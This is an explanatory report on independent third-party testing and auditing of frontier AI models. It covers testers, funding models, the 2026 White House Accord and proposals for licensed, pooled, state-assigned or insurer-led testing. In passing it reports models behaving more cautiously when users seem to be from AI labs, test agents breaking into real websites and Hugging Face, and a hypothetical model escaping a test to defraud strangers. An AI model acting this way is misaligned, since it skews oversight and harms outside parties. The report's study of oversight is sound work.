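# Independent paid testing of AI systems and its use for legal compliance

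## What third-party AI testing is and who does it

Third-party AI testing is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by an organisation separate from both the company and its customers. Developers are companies that train AI models, and frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, for unintended behaviour, and for weak points in the safeguards against both. Some also examine how the developer protects its models from theft, who decides on a release, and whether staff follow its published rules.

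Developers do much of AI testing themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that this makes them both the creators of the technology and its main assessors. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, had already told a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The usual remedy is to use outside testers, but they depend on the developer for access to the model and often for money.

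### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards work. In June 2026 the non-profit METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and its raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model produces before its answer, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then began running the model on a set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is roughly how long a task the model can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Evaluations like this produce a measurement, usually with caveats, and have no pass mark.

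An audit checks a company's practices or claims against a stated standard and ends in a signed opinion. Software companies routinely buy an audit called a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant compares the company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality with criteria from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. The accountant can do this without testing an AI model. An audit of a frontier developer might check whether the company follows its own safety framework, which is its published plan for identifying and reducing severe risks.

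Certification is a formal statement that a model or company meets a standard, and it may carry legal effect. An early example is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. One purchase can therefore include an evaluation, an audit and a certificate, which is partly why people confuse the three terms.

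Specialists disagree on the vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term and "verification" for confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. It uses "audit" only for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technologies and claims. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts even exploratory evaluations as audits. A politician who calls for "audits" may mean either, and the two require different skills.

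The term "third party" comes from the older practice of checking products. In first-party testing, a developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, a customer tests it, as when a bank tries out a model before buying. A third party is neither seller nor buyer. The term doesn't specify who chooses or pays the tester. Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors on this basis, separating those inside the developer, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors or academics. Most of the argument over third-party testing is about how much is lost when the developer selects and pays the tester.

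OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists three functions for outsiders: checking the developer's tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning, applying different methods to see whether the conclusion holds, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Only the first two are checks on the developer. The Forum describes the third as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity, so a developer can truthfully report "third-party assessment" when the outsiders mostly provided extra expertise or labour.

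### Who does the testing

METR and Transluce are the best-known non-profit evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Transluce is a research lab led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found in August 2026 that models change their answers slightly depending on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious when the user seems to work at an AI lab, which could distort test results.

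Other organisations specialise in one kind of problem. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer's intentions, and Goodfire analyses models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Vals AI compares models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance.

Accounting and certification firms come from financial and security auditing. One of them is Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that also sells AI assurance. Its chief executive, Avani Desai, thinks such firms know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence, while technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers work. In Desai's view, neither background qualifies anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

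Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that developers then fixed.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) studies and promotes auditing. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched it as a non-profit in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), together with the *Frontier AI Auditing* paper.

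### Where the money comes from

Testers need staff, computing power and access to models. Support for all this comes in several forms, and many testers combine them.

- Fees. In the developer-pays model, the developer chooses its tester and pays the bill, as a listed company does with its accountants. Governments can be clients as well: METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.
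- Free model credits. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a small unit of text, and a long series of tests consumes a great many tokens. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies but makes use of what it calls "significant free tokens".
- Donations and grants. METR lives mainly on these. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. It does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI has taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, as The Decoder reported, and from the AI Underwriting Company, the business behind AIUC-1.
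- Pooled funds. Developers or governments pay into a common fund, and the fund chooses and pays the testers. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours this for AI, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.
- Taxes. Public budgets pay for government institutes. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, for the institutes and for outside auditors alike.

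METR's case shows that testers don't divide neatly into paid and unpaid. A tester can refuse all payment from a developer and still rely on that developer for free credits and access to the model.

### From pilot tests to the White House Accord

Outside testing of frontier models began informally. In 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some observers took these tests for audits, but METR later said they were not. The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share their findings with outsiders, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

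By 2026 politicians were asking for much more. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The same month Google called for audits of frontier models under government oversight (Hashim, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, 2026). That summer, AI agents undergoing tests of their hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in their own tests in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries. These accidents strengthened the case for outside scrutiny, but they also showed that a test can do harm when the tester's controls fail.

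The demand peaked in September. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators inside frontier companies. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). California's governor signed laws that create a registry of evaluators and set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs are private testing bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems.

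On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which the companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works and problems get fixed. The company will also work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator", who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent board committee will receive reports from the internal team and the external assessor and make sure the company acts on them.

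The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but an analysis in the National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. It sets no qualifications, independence standard or testing method for external auditors, does not require their findings to be published, and gives the government no part in choosing or approving them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Desai objects that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is evident in the Accord's text.

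The signatories added that it may make sense, over time, to turn these steps into law. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, went a little further in October. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

On 3 December, the companies (the White House now listed SpaceX in place of xAI) agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI had already signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observes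 that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd. An audit needs a standard to check against, but the companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to write and put in place their own minimum standards for their internal controls.

People who want outsiders to test AI disagree on three questions. The first is whether a testing body can learn enough, by working across many developers, to judge systems that only a few companies know how to build. The second is how far payment and the need for access distort what testers report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about being careful "because we want them to let us back in". The third is whether a regulator can accept a private tester's report as proof that a developer has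 met a legal duty to test.

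## The case for licensed private testers paid by developers

People who want private organisations to do most AI testing usually want the government to license those organisations. The most detailed plan of this kind is the "regulatory market" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). An updated version appeared in the journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026.

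Hadfield and Clark argue that investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for governing it, because few people can profit from such tools. A market in oversight, they say, would give engineers a reason to leave the developers and build these tools. They doubt that governments could do this work even with the same engineers, since public bodies rarely take the financial risks that invention requires.

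### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark think existing AI rules fail in two ways. First, governments say that a system must be "fair" or "robust" without specifying what measured performance that requires. Canada's rules for soft toys, by contrast, specify the angle of the fabric, the time it takes to catch fire and how far the flame may travel. Second, governments leave the missing detail to industry standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mostly of company engineers. Those engineers then decide political questions, such as what counts as discrimination, and the public can't easily read the standards they write. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

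Their alternative has four steps.

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. To get one, a regulator must show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
3. The law requires every developer to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The developer chooses which one and can switch. The contract, backed by the government's authorisation, allows the regulator to impose requirements and collect fines.
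4. The government keeps checking results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

A private regulator in this scheme has far more power than METR or Apollo Research has today. It writes rules, monitors its clients and punishes them.

The 2026 version applies the scheme to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If the government wanted to stop people using frontier models to make biological weapons, it would announce when it will start licensing red-teaming organisations and when developers must have contracts with them. A group of experts would then judge each applicant against the general principle that its tests must justify high confidence that attackers couldn't get dangerous help from the model. Over time the experts would add further requirements or specific measurements. Hadfield and Clark expect today's non-profit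 testers either to attract much larger donations or to become companies and raise investment.

Licensed regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they aren't supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because the licence sets that level for all of them. This works best where the government can count the harm, as with car crashes, which are common enough that officials could compare one regulator's clients with another's. Biological attacks are so rare that a regulator with poor tests could have a spotless record for years, so the expert group would have to judge the quality of the tests directly. To do that, the government would need much of the expertise it lacks, and that lack is why Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators. They partly accept this, writing that the government would still have to hire technical staff and pay for serious oversight.

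### Making it voluntary

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but drops their requirement that developers take part. Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies. A developer may ask one of them to certify that it meets the body's safety and security standards, and the body audits it every year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort law, so people harmed when a customer misuses its model can't sue it for damages.

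A developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for instance if a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds strangers. Ball would accept weaker versions, such as a safe harbour that applies only when the damage is below $500 million.

Ball defends the trade by comparing AI to other basic services. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. AI has even more uses than a telephone, so a court could call almost any misuse of it foreseeable. Ball thinks that without a scheme like his, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real safety standards through individual lawsuits.

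Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball proposes to discourage this through collective punishment. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. The commission would find it hardest to use against a certifier covering most of the industry, where it is most needed, because revoking that licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once.

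The safe harbour also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. The Dispatch points out that this gives anyone who favours private governance a reason to resist reforms that soften liability law, since they would make certification less valuable. A developer that doesn't fear lawsuits, or expects to fail certification, can choose not to take part.

Fathom's model is close to Ball's, but its legal reward for compliance varies. The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a podcast with Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman, describes a California bill that offered compliant developers liability protection. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout filed with the Minnesota House, treats such protection as optional and relies mainly on a "gold standard" seal that developers can show to customers.

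By June 2026 Fathom had given up on purely voluntary participation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that participation should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and stay voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. This brings Fathom back towards Hadfield and Clark's position on compulsion. But Fathom also says that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one, so competition would be weakest for the catastrophic risks.

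### What the argument assumes

Supporters of all these plans say that public agencies lack the staff and speed to test frontier models, and resources are indeed short. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing body, at $15 million and calls it too small for reliable, systematic testing. But Congress could change that budget. Governments can also sometimes write technical rules. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, though they add that nobody yet knows how this affects the quality and cost of the models. The case for a private market is also weaker when there are few developers to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that, with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessment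 could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

The case for private testers also assumes that they would stay close enough to the technology to keep their methods current, which depends on whom they can hire. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a federal mandate would make independent verification its own field, but concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the AI companies. Testers would have to recruit from the firms they judge, and some recruits would still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the testers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry backgrounds. Each of these measures would make testers more independent but shrink the pool of people they can hire.

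Hadfield and Clark say that competition between regulators could fail if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They hope that a global market would supply enough companies. In their example, seven regulators check facial recognition systems, and each country licenses the ones whose methods it trusts. But far fewer companies build frontier models than sell facial recognition, so a regulator of frontier developers might have one or two large clients and be unable to afford to lose either. Even if regulators had more clients, developers would have an incentive to choose the cheapest and least troublesome one. Competition improves testing only if the government can spot bad testing and punish it, so the plan depends heavily on the agency that issues the licences. Hadfield and Clark cite two cases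 in which such supervision failed: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

Supporters also like that developers, rather than taxpayers, would pay for testing, although taxpayers would still fund the licensing agency. But a government could also charge developers a levy to fund testing, so developer funding is not a reason to let each developer choose its own tester.

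Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that private governance can do some things the government can't, but can't replace government. In the strongest version of their case, elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable and private specialists work out how to measure it.

### AVERI's case for private auditors

AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage launched in January, argues for a similar division but gives the private side less power. Its auditors would check a developer's claims and practices against standards and report what they found, but they wouldn't write binding rules or collect fines. Brundage and colleagues want audits that are mostly private but publicly overseen, as in finance. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the profession. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's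 accreditation. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal.

Besides the usual points about staff and speed, Brundage and colleagues argue that if governments did all the audits, one institution would control nearly every check on AI. Governments already regulate AI, enforce the rules and have their own national security interests in the technology. Private auditors would spread control of those checks among organisations with different incentives and weaknesses.

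AVERI expects much of the demand for audits to come from the market. A company that buys an AI model could rely on a shared audit instead of running its own tests. Insurers, some of which now exclude harm caused by AI, could use audit results to decide what to cover and at what price. Investors might insist on an audit before investing very large sums. Fortune adds that shareholders could sue if a leading developer went public without using auditors and its share price later fell sharply after something went wrong.

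These buyers would pay mainly for protection against their own losses. A law firm wants to know whether a model invents court cases. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model helps terrorists, because the victims would probably be strangers. A developer's insurer does care about harm to strangers, but only to the extent that they can win damages from the developer. Ball's safe harbour, the other plan for creating demand, would reduce insurers' demand for audits by removing many of those claims.

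The historical evidence that market demand leads companies to accept outside testing is mixed. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation whose certificates companies buy because customers avoid uncertified goods. They also acknowledge that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after a disaster. Drug approval became compulsory in the United States after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. In AI, the clearest pressure for outside testing in 2026 was political. OpenAI signed its November contracts with four testers partly to meet its promises to the White House.

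The supporters of private testing are also a fairly small, connected group. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists Hadfield and Ball among AVERI's advisers and Fathom among its funders. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and would benefit from more auditing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered AVERI free use of their models. The supporters' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately, though these ties don't make their arguments wrong.

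### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for federal law. Anthropic's plan (2026) would require each large developer to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes two outside checks: a yearly audit and a periodic technical assessment.

| | Anthropic: independent evaluator | OpenAI: yearly audit | OpenAI: technical assessment |
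|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | The developer's risk report, including its estimate of catastrophic risk | Compliance with safety rules and with the developer's own safety framework | Security, safeguards, internal use of powerful models, and progress towards AI that speeds up AI research |
| Who sets the standard | The law defines catastrophic risk; government helps develop standards for evaluators | Unnamed; the audits should follow "common standards" | CAISI |
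| Who licenses the tester | Government, if it adopts a licensing system | Nobody named | CAISI certifies it |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer, though government could assign one at random in high-stakes cases | The developer | Not specified |

Fathom's comparison of the plans favours Anthropic's. It criticises OpenAI for letting developers retain their own auditors instead of using government-licensed ones. This criticism is fair for the yearly audit, but it leaves out the CAISI-certified assessors OpenAI proposes for technical assessments. Fathom also credits Anthropic with having CAISI set the safety outcomes, but Anthropic's recommendations for developers refer to an unnamed "Agency" and present licensing as something to explore. OpenAI's plan for technical assessments is more definite than Anthropic's about who licenses the tester.

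Anthropic proposes tougher consequences for a bad result. One option it offers lawmakers is an agency that could stop a developer from releasing further models. OpenAI would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release but give it no power to block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

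Neither company asks for Ball's bargain. Anthropic says compliance should not give developers immunity, a safe harbour or a legal presumption in their favour. OpenAI rejects "blanket" safe harbours, which leaves room for narrower ones. Neither company wants to leave testing mainly to a private market. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent, and says government evaluators might eventually replace private ones. OpenAI's *Advancing AI Safety Through State and Federal Action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

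In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, although the June blueprint had already asked Congress for yearly outside audits. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. The bigger change from June was that an independent organisation would decide whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, whereas the June audit would check whether the developer followed the rules and its own safety framework. Under the bill, a developer could therefore follow its own plan fully and still fail.

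## The case for testers whom developers neither choose nor pay

Under most current proposals for licensed testing, developers would hire the organisations that judge them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay their IVOs under the FRONTIER Act and the plans of Hadfield, Ball and Fathom.

Some people who object to developers choosing and paying their own testers still want private organisations to do the testing, provided the developer controls neither the choice of tester nor the tester's income. Both conditions matter, because a tester chosen by developers would have to please them to get work, even if a neutral fund paid it. If officials chose the tester, it could still go easy on a developer that set its fee or might later hire it for something else.

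Four designs try to meet these conditions, and none meets both completely.

| Design | Who pays | Who selects the tester | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing fees | Donors, with free model credits from developers | Developer and tester, by agreement | The public, when the tester publishes |
| Pooled funding | Developers, through a common fund; governments or donors may add money | The fund | Depends on the plan; Anthropic wants a published review |
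| Assignment by the state | Developers, through audit fees | State officials | The state, unredacted |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer |

### Refusing the developer's money

METR already works this way, taking no fees from AI companies and no gifts from frontier developers' employees. It also refuses donations made at an employee's direction, such as through a foundation. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR reduces conflicts where it can and, in its report on the company, discloses any that remain.

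These rules make hiring harder. METR's work includes judging developers' arguments that their models are safe, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, says these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards. People who can follow such arguments could often work at a frontier developer instead, so METR has to compete for them using donated money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends payment, arguing that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries.

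In 2026 METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model credits for the investigation. METR used them on a model from the family involved in the attack. Credits are a weaker inducement than cash, since METR can't pay salaries with them, but OpenAI could have refused to provide them.

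Access is probably a bigger problem than fees. Rif Saurous, a member of METR's technical staff, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them, CalMatters reported. The pressure on METR comes from its need for access, not from fees, and only the developer's consent or a law can provide that access.

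Donors may have preferences too. A developer might suspect that people who donate because they fear humans will lose control of AI would welcome alarming findings. But METR has many supporters, which limits the influence of any one of them.

METR's rules bind only METR. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter about how developers should use outside evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developer's own safety staff. With several groups examining the same model, a developer gains less by dropping a critical one, and a group that plays down a problem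 risks being contradicted by another. But the developer would still choose the testers and could pick several friendly ones.

### Paying testers from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that donations are too small and unpredictable to support testing across the industry. They propose an AI Assessment Fund, into which each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would cover the credits for 25 inquiries the size of METR's, though not the staff.

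Koivula and Tlaie note that these sums are close to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies. The comparison suggests that developers could afford the contribution. It doesn't support the case for a fund, because listed companies hire and pay their auditors directly, which is the arrangement the fund is meant to replace.

The fund would choose the testers as well as pay them. It would set minimum qualifications, such as a record in red-teaming and strong internal security, and approve testing methods. Testers would have a protected way to report interference. After a set period, the fund would move a tester to a different company, much as the United Kingdom requires listed companies to change auditors. Rotation stops a tester from becoming dependent on one company, but it wastes some of what the tester has learned about that company's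 systems. Koivula and Tlaie accept that long partnerships can be more efficient.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This separation should ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. But the plan relies on contributions from the Forum's members, which are the companies that the fund would test. If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers would therefore have some of the same reasons to avoid offending developers that individual testers have now. Under a compulsory levy, developers could not threaten to withdraw their money.

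The plan's main historical precedent makes voluntary funding look more promising than it should. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, the German family of safety inspection bodies. Boiler owners had an obvious reason to pay, since a faulty boiler could wreck their own premises. AI developers have less reason to fund strict inspection, since a catastrophe might mostly harm people outside their companies.

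Caroline Siegel-Singh's version of the fund would take money from governments as well as companies, which would make it less dependent on any one developer. She compares the current system to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She also thinks evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. A fund would need this kind of information to tell good testers from bad ones.

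Changing who pays for the test would still leave other financial ties. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company. A central fund that paid only for audits would not have removed those fees. AI testers could face a similar conflict of interest, because some already supply developers with specialised expertise and extra staff. A fund would have to restrict such work, as well as other ties that Koivula and Tlaie mention, such as owning shares in a developer or later taking a job there.

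Anthropic's endorsement of pooled funding is fairly loose. In its June plan, it says that safeguards for evaluators "could include" a common industry fund or a waiting period before they take jobs elsewhere. The aim is to keep evaluators "financially independent of any given developer", but a common fund can do that and still leave them dependent on developers as a group. Anthropic is firmer in requiring that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and that the people doing the review have no major conflicts. It doesn't specify whether an ordinary evaluation fee would count as a financial interest.

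Anthropic's option of letting an agency block further releases would put more pressure on developers to choose good testers and keep them informed. The agency could seek such a ban, or a fine, if a developer's evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough, or lacked the time or access to do the work properly.

### Letting officials assign testers

California's government is considering a more direct way to stop developers from choosing their testers. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency wants every large frontier developer to be tested independently throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would write the minimum safety standards.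 Licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill. The agency also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to IVOs instead of letting companies hire them. In the regulatory market model of Gillian Hadfield, one of four outside experts who advised on the report, each developer chooses its regulator and can switch to another. Assignment would be a large change to that model.

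Developers might still pay testers who were assigned to them. The agency proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which assumes that the companies will keep paying those fees. The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project meant to widen access to AI, rather than testers. If it rose with the fee, it would also make longer, more thorough audits more expensive for developers.

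Having the developer pay may do less harm when officials pick the tester. If the state also fixed the fee in advance, the developer couldn't reward a mild report with more money or punish a harsh one by hiring another tester. If the tester negotiated its fee with the developer, or could sell the developer other services, it would still have some incentive to write a mild report.

The agency's plan also addresses the access problem that METR can't solve alone. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that evaluators would get full access to the people and information they need, and that companies would have to prove they were following the rules. If a company couldn't, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of developing further models. A company that kept evaluators out would therefore hurt its case. Evaluators would also check each company's emergency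 plan for shutting down its models, a precaution the agency added because of the year's incidents with escaped agents.

The plan's main weakness is a shortage of testers. Wiblin, who supports the plan, says there aren't yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every lab in depth. Officials can assign work only if they have several capable testers to choose from, and for some kinds of test, such as looking for signs that a model is covertly working against its developer, they might find just one or two. The officials would also need enough expertise to match the tester to the job.

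Anthropic's idea of random assignment could help by making it harder for a developer to lobby for a friendly tester. Government agencies would first rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then pick at random from the highly rated ones. Economists tried random assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, together with central payment and back-checks, and the auditors' reports became more truthful.

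Compulsory testing may also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. This can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes. An assigned tester might get every document it had a right to see but little informal help in understanding them.

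The recommendations are not law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin notes that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. California's existing auditor statutes do not require any developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The agency's report covers only catastrophic risks, though its advisers argue that a supply of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms.

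### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would assess each developer before deciding whether to cover it and what premium to charge. An insurer that covered a dangerous model would have to pay claims out of its own capital, whereas an IVO that approved one might keep its fee and perhaps lose its licence later. Developers could still look for a cheap insurer, but an insurer that underpriced the risk would expect to lose money.

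According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers often act as private regulators because safer customers make fewer claims. Fewer claims let an insurer lower its premiums and attract more business, and once it has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any further fall in losses. Car insurers therefore offer safety training and use telematics devices to record how customers drive. An AI insurer could similarly charge a developer less for passing regular security tests, and could hire a specialist such as Apollo Research to run them.

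This works only if the insurer can find out what its customer is doing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers often can't see which AI models a business uses, how it governs them, or whether the safety controls it describes exist. They therefore can't tell careful customers from careless ones, or notice when a customer takes more risks after buying cover. The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security, and though they had learned to price the risk, they did little to reduce it.

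CSIS is mainly discussing businesses that use AI. An insurer of a frontier developer would at least know whose models it was covering, but it would still need access and expert testers, so compulsory insurance would give testers a new client. The insurer would have no commercial reason to publish what the testers found. Unless the law required disclosure, the public might learn only that the developer was insured.

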